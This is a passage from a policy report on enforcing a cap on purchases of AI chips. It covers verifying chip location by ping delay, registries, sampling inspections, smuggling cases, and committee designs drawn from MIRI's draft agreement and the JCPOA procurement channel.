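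Mobile phones already have a system of this kind. Each phone has a unique number, which it transmits when it joins a network, and the network can refuse phones reported stolen. That makes a stolen phone much less useful. AI chips do not depend on an outside network in this way, since a company can train a model in a building with no internet connection. IAPS describes a stronger measure called region locking, in which a chip slows down or stops working if nobody can verify its location. Governments might refuse to buy chips that a foreign authority could switch off, so region locking would be much harder to agree on than a registry.

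### Measuring distance by travel time

An overseer can check a chip's location remotely by measuring a signal's delay, a method also called a ping. Satellite navigation is more precise, to between 3 and 100 metres, but IAPS prefers the delay method because satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre and cheap equipment can fake them.

A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

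maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after querying it, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 18 milliseconds. A radio link could be faster than fibre, but even at the speed of light, a chip that replied in 4 milliseconds would be at most 600 kilometres away.

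A short delay proves that the chip is near the landmark, because the owner cannot make a reply arrive before the signal has had time to travel. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, so a long delay proves very little. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a researcher named Grunewald says the purpose is to rule out that a chip is farther away than its intended buyer. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance that each delay allows.

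Real networks make the area larger than the formula gives, because cables do not run in straight lines, data waits at busy junctions, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance in fibre. Software can correct for typical delays, but if the owner has a private fibre line, the delays are shorter than typical and the corrected estimate may place the chip too close to the landmark.

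Estimates of the accuracy vary widely:

- IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method.
- Foundation for American Innovation's *the chip security act a bipartisan solution to chip smuggling*, which supports a legal requirement for such checks, gives a median of about 60 miles (97 kilometres).
- Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the limit at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a Tech Times report cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

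Any of these except the upper end of the IAPS range would usually show whether a chip meant for Malaysia was in China. None would reliably distinguish a declared data centre from an undeclared one in the same city. Even a country cap would be hard to enforce near some borders, because central Singapore is less than 32 kilometres from Johor Bahru in Malaysia. A cap on individual companies would need further evidence, since a location check does not show who owns or rents the chip.

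The landmarks themselves would be cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites earlier research suggesting that fewer than 500 of them could give good accuracy worldwide. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is under $2,000 per landmark for a network of 500, so the estimate probably fits a smaller network around the countries of most concern.

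Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use another machine in a permitted country to send the replies. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security problem and think it would probably require better chip security. IAPS expects that a registry combined with location checks would make large-scale deception impractical for most private smugglers, though perhaps not for governments. If a registered chip stays offline, the overseer would know that it has not replied, but would have to send someone to find out whether its owner had smuggled it, stored it or thrown it away.

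### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 as an optional service for data centre operators. Customers install a program that sends readings from their GPUs to Nvidia. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that the program can estimate a chip's location from these readings and the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products were still in permitted places.

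The software covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, though nobody outside Nvidia has checked the company's figures. If that number is close to the true total, it is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in the worldwide count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, no list of chip models and no consequence for companies that refuse.

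Older chips may be difficult to include. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports, and according to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says these work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the H100. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a standard software update could add location checks to chips that Nvidia has already exported, and cites a demonstration on an H100, which suggests that the older hardware can support them. But a company that has bought smuggled chips has no reason to install the update.

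Legitimate customers may accept the software if it gets them chips sooner. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt it if it helped with approvals (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A purchase cap could use the same incentive by releasing a buyer's next allowance only after the buyer accounts for its existing chips.

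### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July, lawmakers were moving to include it in the annual defence bill. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it on 3 December, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

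The act directs the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This does not have to be a ping. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic certificates from American companies that control the chips themselves;
- pings through a trusted landmark server;
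- other mechanisms that the Commerce Department chooses.

The department could therefore comply with the law by accepting certificates from American cloud companies and inspecting everyone else. The committee's March 2026 text sets a deadline of one year after enactment, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). If Congress kept that deadline and enacted the bill in December 2026, the requirement could begin as late as December 2027.

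The industry has disagreed about whether the checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes his account more plausible.

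The act would help a purchase cap mainly by establishing tracking equipment and practices. It covers only chips sent abroad, while most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. It also aims to detect diversion to countries such as China, so a chip resold to another company in a permitted country could go undetected.

### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors can start without new technology. They visit a data centre, read the serial numbers on its chips and compare them with the registry. Scher and Thiergart suggest leaving security cameras behind to show whether anyone later removes chips. The main drawback is political, because a government has to let foreign inspectors into sites it may regard as secret.

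Inspectors do not need to read every serial number. Suppose an owner has diverted a share m of its registered chips, and the inspector chooses n chips at random from the registry and asks to see them. Each chip is present with a probability of 1 − m. The chance that at least one is missing is therefore:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

In the earlier example, Company A had secretly resold 3,000 of its 10,000 registered H100s, so m is 0.3. Checking only ten chips would find at least one missing with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

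An inspector would have to check more chips to detect a smaller diversion. The table gives the number needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip when 100,000 are registered.

| Chips missing | Share of the registry | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 1,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |

The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends on the share of missing chips they want to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the registry. Inspectors can therefore check a large owner with a small sample, but they could miss the loss of many chips. If they drew 300 chips from all 15.7 million that researchers have traced to an owner and found every one, they could be fairly confident that less than 1% were missing, but 1% would be 157,000 chips. To detect smaller losses, they would need a separate sample for each large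 owner or a much larger worldwide sample.

The formula also assumes that chips go missing independently, but an owner is more likely to sell whole servers. If each server holds eight chips and the owner has sold 1% of its servers, an inspector learns little more from reading all eight numbers in a server than from reading one. The inspector would have to visit about 300 servers instead of checking 300 chips in 38 servers.

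Which chips an inspector checks, and when, matters as much as how many. An owner that chose the sample would show only chips it still had. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act's text asks for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which could give owners time to prepare. Short notice also makes it harder for owners to bring in chips from another site, though inspectors can detect such transfers by recording serial numbers and visiting several sites at once. A missing chip does not prove smuggling, since chips break and owners send them for repair. The inspector would therefore ask for the paperwork and then enlarge the sample.

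### Smuggling cases and estimates

The public evidence on AI chip smuggling comes largely from attempts to evade US export controls on China. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the government said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. Courts may not uphold all of the charges, which concern chips worth billions of dollars.

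In November 2025, the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly sending AI chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, in one of the larger cases, it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips there. A House committee release, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, describes both cases. At $30,000 a chip, each billion dollars would buy about 33,000 chips, or somewhat fewer if the money also paid for complete servers.

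Other figures cover more of the trade but are less well documented. The office of Senator Mike Rounds referred to reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Eight deals of $100 million would buy about 27,000 chips at the same price. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, gives an estimate of 140,000 advanced chips diverted to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. That is $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, which is plausible for goods that are hard to obtain but does not confirm the quantity.

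If the estimate of 140,000 is roughly right, the smuggled chips were a small part of world production. Nvidia alone had shipped more than 3 million GPUs to data centres the year before. But that many chips would exceed a year's allowance under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip matched an H100 and all of them worked together, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven months.

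#### The Megaspeed investigation

US authorities suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, diverted restricted Nvidia chips. The allegation is unproven, and the government had announced no charges against the company by mid-November 2026. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, its agents visited Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

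The investigation had run for about two years without a public finding. A committee that needed proof before acting would have let two yearly caps expire in that time. Better records could shorten the early stages of an investigation. Commerce had to request Nvidia's sales records months after opening the case, but a registry would have made them available on the first day.

Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that it had found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET. Gigabyte's records identified the first buyer, but its statement did not explain how the servers reached Shanghai. A registry that covered every later transfer would either have identified the next holder or shown that the Malaysian customer had failed to report the sale.

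#### Rewards for informants

Smugglers need drivers, technicians and accountants, any of whom might report them. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines BIS collected from their reports. BIS would have 60 days to open an investigation into a credible report, and employers could not punish the informant. The bill still needed House approval. Rewards could be especially useful for finding sites too small for satellites to recognise, though smaller sites also have fewer employees who might come forward.

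### How many chips researchers can account for

The best public count of AI chips comes from Epoch AI. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used its data to see how many of the world's 20.2 million "frontier" AI chips outsiders could account for.

| What researchers know | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, without a named company | 1.12 million | 6% |
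| Smaller or unknown owners elsewhere | 3.36 million | 17% |

Tracing a chip to its owner does not show which building it is in. Epoch AI's inventory of data centres located facilities holding only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. The inventory covers only the largest sites and uses public sources, so this low figure is a poor guide to how many chips a determined search could find. Its researchers found candidate sites in news and company documents, then confirmed the details with building permits and satellite images. A committee with the power to demand addresses from the owners of the 15.7 million traced chips would locate many more.

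Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million with no known owner. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is high, since a million H100s at 40% utilisation could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. That many chips would also need around a gigawatt of electricity, as much as the largest data centres in the world, so a hidden stock that large would almost certainly have to be spread over many places.

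The limit also depends on the companies named as owners still having the 15.7 million traced chips. This would no longer be true after a secret resale like Company A's.

### What satellites and electricity records can find

Satellites can be used to look for data centres without the host country's permission, and large ones stand out because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, even though the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

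Smaller sites look more ordinary. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the training compute each site could produce in a year at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Data centres of at least this power worldwide | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | 335 to 1,325 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
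| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The number of data centres determines how much inspection work remains after the satellite search. If twenty teams of inspectors each visited one site per working day, they could cover 1,325 data centres in about three months. Visiting 30,000 would take six years, and that figure would include only known data centres.

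Electricity records can narrow the search for undeclared chips if the power company cooperates. AI chips draw steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A load of 0.1 megawatts is even less informative, because millions of ordinary businesses use that much.

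The 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection rests on little evidence. It comes from a computer classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Those four drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The misses could also be due to chance, since a classifier that recognised half of all small sites would miss all four about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

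The limit also holds only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

### Which task fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the overseer's enforcement work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They argue that the search for undeclared chips will fail first as the regulated quantity shrinks. Inspectors can monitor a known chip equally easily in a cluster of any size, and factories can number each chip they produce. But smaller hidden sites are harder to recognise and could fit in more buildings.

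The ceilings on training runs from earlier proposals support this argument. To complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a hidden site would need about 80,000 H100s and 80 megawatts, eight times the satellite limit. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 800 H100s, which satellites would probably miss. Scher and colleagues proposed a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 80 chips in a container could reach in the same time. Ceilings would need to fall as algorithms improve, because training an equally capable model would take less compute.

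Given the smuggling evidence, the sale and resale of new chips may be a larger gap today than small hidden sites, even if hidden sites are the harder problem in principle. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the control of new chips solvable, but they assume that governments track every chip and normally refuse transfers outside the monitored system, and they leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles. No government has such a system. The estimate of 140,000 diverted chips in one year, if correct, is far above the number at which they expect the search for hidden sites to become difficult.

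A purchase cap also makes small sites a problem earlier than a ceiling on large training runs does. A site with 1,000 H100s could not reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year by itself, so an overseer concerned only with such runs could ignore it unless it worked with others. Under a purchase cap, every undeclared chip counts toward the buyer's limit. Ten such sites would put a buyer that had already used its allowance of 100,000 chips 10% over the limit, and satellite images might not reveal any of them.

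If the overseer did gain control of new chips, the undeclared stock would gradually matter less. Chips in intensive use last about five or six years, and at the recent rate of improvement a five-year-old chip is about one eleventh as fast as a new one. But a small, steady flow of smuggled chips would maintain the stock. If each chip lasts five years, smuggling 28,000 a year would keep 140,000 in operation indefinitely.

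## The committee: decisions, inspections and responses to a breach

If an inspector finds 3,000 chips missing from a data centre, the committee still has to decide whether a buyer has broken the cap and how to respond. In the UN committee on North Korea, Russia and China blocked decisions on breaches whenever other governments asked for them, so better evidence made no difference. A compute committee with the same voting rule could fail in the same way.

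No such committee exists for AI chips. Two designs show how one could work: a draft agreement that would put the United States and China jointly in charge of AI hardware, and the channel through which the UN approved sensitive sales to Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal.

### Who could block each decision

The committee would have to receive reports, keep the tally, grant exceptions, order inspections, find breaches and trigger consequences. The table shows who could block each task. It assumes fifteen member governments, as in the North Korea committee, so a two-thirds vote requires ten members and any six can block it.

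| Task | Under consensus | Under a two-thirds vote | Under one national regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | A government that withholds them | A government that withholds them | A company that hides a deal |
| Keep the tally | Any member, if the counting rules are still open | Six members, if the counting rules are still open | A court, if a company challenges the count |
| Grant an exception | Any member | Six members | The regulator itself |
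| Order an inspection | Any member, including the one under suspicion | Six members, or a host that refuses entry | A court at home, or a foreign government abroad |
| Find a breach | Any member, including the accused | Six members | A court on appeal |
| Trigger consequences | Any member, unless they are automatic | Six members, unless they are automatic | A court, or a government that overrules the regulator |

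The effect of a deadlocked committee depends on whether sales can go ahead without a vote. Fuel shipments to North Korea could continue until the committee's secretary announced that the cap was nearly full, so deadlock helped the buyer. Requiring the committee to approve sales in advance would mean that a deadlock stops them.

A compute cap could set default outcomes so that most decisions wouldn't need a vote. Sales within a buyer's allowance would go ahead automatically, and sales above it would be illegal unless the committee granted an exception. An inspection would also go ahead unless ten members voted to cancel it. A government suspected of a breach would then need nine other members to vote with it to block an inspection, which it could block alone if the committee decided by consensus.

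A national regulator can act faster because it doesn't have to persuade other governments. But it has no right to inspect data centres abroad, and a new government may drop its rules, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The US-China council in MIRI's agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 has two governing bodies. The Executive Council makes the political decisions, and its first members are the United States and China. The Coalition Technical Body runs the monitoring under a Director-General, whom the council appoints for four years.

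The council can act only if all its members agree, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries may join the agreement, but they can vote only if they gain a seat on the council. A two-thirds rule would make no difference to a council of two, because both members would still have to agree, but on a council of three, two members could outvote the third.

Many of the proposed powers would also suit a purchase cap. Each country would have 120 days to register all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and would update the register at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve the transfer. The body would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction, so owners could not make room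 for new chips by pretending to scrap old ones.

The council could also limit the total number of AI chips produced each year, allowing enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. This is the closest the agreement comes to a purchase cap, but the text gives no figure and no method for dividing the chips among buyers. Either country could block any such limit.

#### Inspections

Members would accept continuous monitoring at declared data centres. If a country suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection, which the council would have to approve by consensus. The host would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. The host and the requesting country would both approve the inspection team. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

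The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this with other sources of evidence. Each country would keep using its satellites and intelligence services, and members would offer asylum to informants and their families. A veto would keep the inspectors out, though it might increase the other side's suspicion.

#### Responses to a suspected breach

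The agreement provides for increasingly severe responses:

1. A country raises its concern with the suspected country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining country can take the matter to the council, which may gather documents or approve a challenge inspection.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.
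4. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence can take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

The United States or China could veto a finding against itself at the third step. The fourth step requires no prior vote, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The agreement therefore depends heavily on the threat of force between the two main powers. Scher and colleagues accept this because they believe that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction.

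A purchase cap needs penalties milder than force, which would be far out of proportion to a company buying 3,000 chips too many. The cap needs penalties that apply without the accused government's consent, such as an automatic deduction from the next year's allowance.

A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government leaving to build more powerful AI would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

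### Exceptions and approval by silence

The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a related draft treaty. It sets the same ceilings on training runs but handles exceptions, approvals and secrecy differently.

| Question | Scher and colleagues | Treaty on the book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants an exception, for example for medical AI? | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes it | The treaty's agency, after a two-thirds vote of its council |
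| How does a developer get approval for a medium-sized run? | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing | Approval is automatic if the agency does not reply within 30 days |
| Who sees the details of declared runs? | The technical body, the United States and China | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation |

If exceptions to the cap required a two-thirds vote, a single rival government could not block one for a hospital or a maker of self-driving cars. But a large group of friendly governments could approve exceptions for one another until the cap had little effect. The committee could prevent this by taking every exception out of a fixed reserve, so that the total stayed the same.

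Automatic approval after 30 days protects developers from an agency that doesn't answer. But the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes if it gives notice, and a country can only appeal against excessive delays. A purchase cap would need a firmer deadline.

### Approving each sale: the Iran procurement channel

The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Iran could still buy nuclear goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and other uses, but the exporting country first had to obtain the UN Security Council's approval (UN Security Council presentation, 2017).

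EEAS's *Information on the Procurement Channel*, a guide from the EU's diplomatic service, describes the route of a proposal. VCDNP's *The JCPOA Procurement Channel*, from a research centre in Vienna, adds the deadlines:

1. The exporting country sent its proposal to the Security Council.
2. The Council forwarded it to the Procurement Working Group, which consisted of China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU as coordinator.
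3. The group had 20 working days to reach a consensus and could extend this to 30.
4. The Security Council then had five days to make the final decision, which it sent to the exporting country in a letter.

A decision could take five to seven weeks. The working group's rules (EEAS, 2016) required an Iranian authority to sign a certificate stating how the buyer would use the goods. The IAEA could attend part of the meetings as an observer.

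The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* criticised the deadlines as too short to check the buyer properly. Iran had previously used companies in the car, oil and dental industries as fronts for military purchases. A compute committee would also have difficulty identifying front companies, but chip sellers would probably complain that seven weeks was too long.

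#### The number of cases

According to the Washington Institute, a think tank, there were only 37 requests in the first two and a half years. This was far lower than many officials had expected, partly because global banks were reluctant to finance Iranian purchases. A later UN Security Council report adds five new proposals and the outcomes of three pending ones. The second column of figures combines the two sources and counts the working group's recommendations as decisions.

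| Outcome | By June 2018 | After the following half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 24 | 28 |
| Rejected | 3 | 4 |
| Withdrawn | 7 | 9 |
| Under review | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 42 |

Iran Watch's *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel* reports two rejections by June 2018 instead of three, but its figures add up to only 36.

These numbers understate the channel's refusals. Kazakhstan considered selling Iran 950 tonnes of natural uranium but never submitted a proposal, because the other powers in the deal warned that they would not approve it. The figures also exclude any sales that bypassed the channel. Iran Watch says a UN report described such sales as alleged. A low number of proposals could therefore mean that Iran was buying little or that it was buying outside the channel.

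The committee handled about 14 cases a year. If each order had been for 1,000 chips, Nvidia's data-centre shipments in 2023 alone would have produced more than 3,000 cases. Seven governments could not examine that many sales one by one, but they could examine the few that exceeded a buyer's allowance or involved a suspicious customer and leave the rest to automatic checks.

#### What became of the channel

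The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran later far exceeded the deal's limits. In a 2025 letter, three of the deal's participants described their efforts to bring both countries back, including through the deal's dispute procedure (UN Security Council, 2025). The working group kept meeting throughout and had held 99 meetings by mid-2025 (UN Security Council, 2025), but it had no proposals to review.

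The channel shows that rival powers can run a joint approval process and meet deadlines, at least for a small number of cases. But it could not remain useful once the larger agreement broke down. A compute committee would be equally vulnerable if a major chip supplier or buyer left.

### Making cheating unprofitable

A buyer that cares only about costs and benefits will obey the cap if:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

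In the earlier example, Company A secretly resells 3,000 H100s to Company C, which has already used its allowance. Suppose the deal earns the two companies $30 million in extra profit. An inspector who checks ten chips at Company A will almost certainly find at least one missing, because 30% of its chips are gone. The probability of detection is therefore close to the share of companies that inspectors visit.

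If inspectors visit 5% of companies, the penalty has to exceed $600 million, since 0.05 × $600 million is $30 million. If they visit 80%, a penalty above $37.5 million is enough. A $600 million fine is more than six times the price of the chips at $30,000 each, and a small cloud company might go bankrupt before paying it.

A larger fine also does more harm when inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse 1% of honest companies and those companies are fined, the expected cost to each honest company is $6 million with the larger fine and $375,000 with the smaller one. Frequent inspections with moderate fines are therefore fairer than rare inspections with very large fines, although they cost the committee more.

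Because chips last for years, inspectors get several chances to find them. A 5% chance of finding them each year gives inspectors about a 23% chance over five years. If the deal still earns its full profit before inspectors discover it, the necessary penalty falls to roughly $130 million.

Detection doesn't deter anyone if the committee cannot agree on a punishment. Suppose inspectors find 80% of violations but the committee rules on only one in ten of those. The chance of punishment is then 8%, and the penalty has to exceed $375 million to deter a violation. If a government friendly to the violator can veto every ruling, the chance is zero and no penalty is large enough.

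The inequality is less useful for governments. A state that expects a powerful AI model to give it a decisive military advantage may value that advantage more than it fears any fine or trade sanction other states could impose. The committee would then have to make cheating fail, for example by finding the chips early enough to stop the project.

### What inspectors would learn

Companies and governments may refuse inspections to protect their secrets. How much an inspector needs to see depends on what the rules limit. To enforce a purchase cap, an inspector has to count chips and read serial numbers, which reveals the size of a data centre and perhaps its layout and cooling. To enforce a ceiling on training runs, the inspector may also need to see the developer's code and data.

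Scher and colleagues would give officials supervised access to both, log what they viewed and forbid them to remove storage devices. But the technical body would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China unfiltered, so an American company's training code could legally reach the Chinese government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan risks leaking sensitive information.

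The treaty on the book's website keeps declared runs confidential, which protects secrets better than full sharing would. If the agency finds a violation, it must give every member enough information to judge the case. But governments have to trust the agency's conclusion that all the other runs were legal, whereas with full sharing they could check the evidence themselves.

Under a purchase cap, the agency could compromise by sharing chip totals and inspection results with all members while keeping addresses, contracts and photographs to itself. If it reported a discrepancy, the accused and complaining countries could examine the evidence for that case. Staff could face criminal penalties for leaks, as Scher and colleagues say IAEA staff do.

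Arms control offers another way to limit what inspectors see. Under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors stayed outside some former missile factories and weighed or scanned the vehicles leaving them. Inspectors could similarly watch the gates of a secret military data centre to check that no chips left. They would still have to go inside at least once to count the chips already there.

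### When the largest buyers hold the votes

In MIRI's design, the United States and China would run the council, so the largest buyers would enforce the rules on themselves. They could block inspections at home and raise limits that hurt their own companies, while keeping strict limits for everyone else.

Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without both countries, and that a small council can change its rules quickly. The two are also rivals, so each has a reason to expose the other's cheating. This argument is convincing for secret violations by one side, but it doesn't help if both want a looser cap. Smaller countries would then have no vote to stop them.

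Iran's role in the procurement channel suggests that a large buyer can safely take part in at least those decisions where deadlock means it gets no chips. Iran sat on the committee that reviewed its purchases, but it couldn't approve any of them alone because every other member also had to agree.

The accused country should have no vote on inspections or findings of a breach. The Montreal Protocol is a partial precedent because a two-thirds majority can act over a country's objection. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms. Drafters would then have to choose between a strict committee without the main buyers and a weaker one that includes them.

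Membership also leaves out Taiwan, whose status China disputes and where TSMC is based. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

### Where Washington and Beijing stood in late 2026

On 25 September 2026, after a summit at the White House, the United States announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two sides would meet by November. According to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

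Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they would keep competing for the lead in AI.

Six days later, the Commerce Department announced new rules on remote access to chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed them. China objects to limits that Washington imposes alone, but that doesn't show whether it would accept a cap that applied to both countries.

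Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. In July he had called for shared international rules and technical standards. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A committee with power over American chip purchases would be hard to reconcile with that position.

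The most specific result of the meeting was an agreement, according to Bessent, between the two presidents that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these announcements proposed a cap on computing power, a shared register of chips or inspections.

They do resemble the early steps that Scher and colleagues outline towards their agreement. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration on forbidden uses of AI, then set up secure communication channels. Next, they would tell each other every year, in confidence, the location and computing capacity of the data centres that run their most important AI systems. They would negotiate binding limits only after that. By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed on a communication channel but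 had announced no exchange of data on chips.

The United States limits which chips China may buy. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, but that they had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own. If Chinese buyers switch to domestic chips, American sales records will cover a shrinking share of China's chips, and a committee would need access to Chinese factories to count them accurately.

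## What a purchase cap does to AI capability

AI models would keep improving even if every buyer reported honestly and stayed within its allowance, because developers keep learning to get more from each chip. By one central estimate, a little over half of recent progress at the frontier would have happened without any growth in training compute. How much a cap would slow AI depends largely on whether finding better methods itself requires ever more computing power, which researchers disagree about.

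### Effective compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers combine hardware and methods in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

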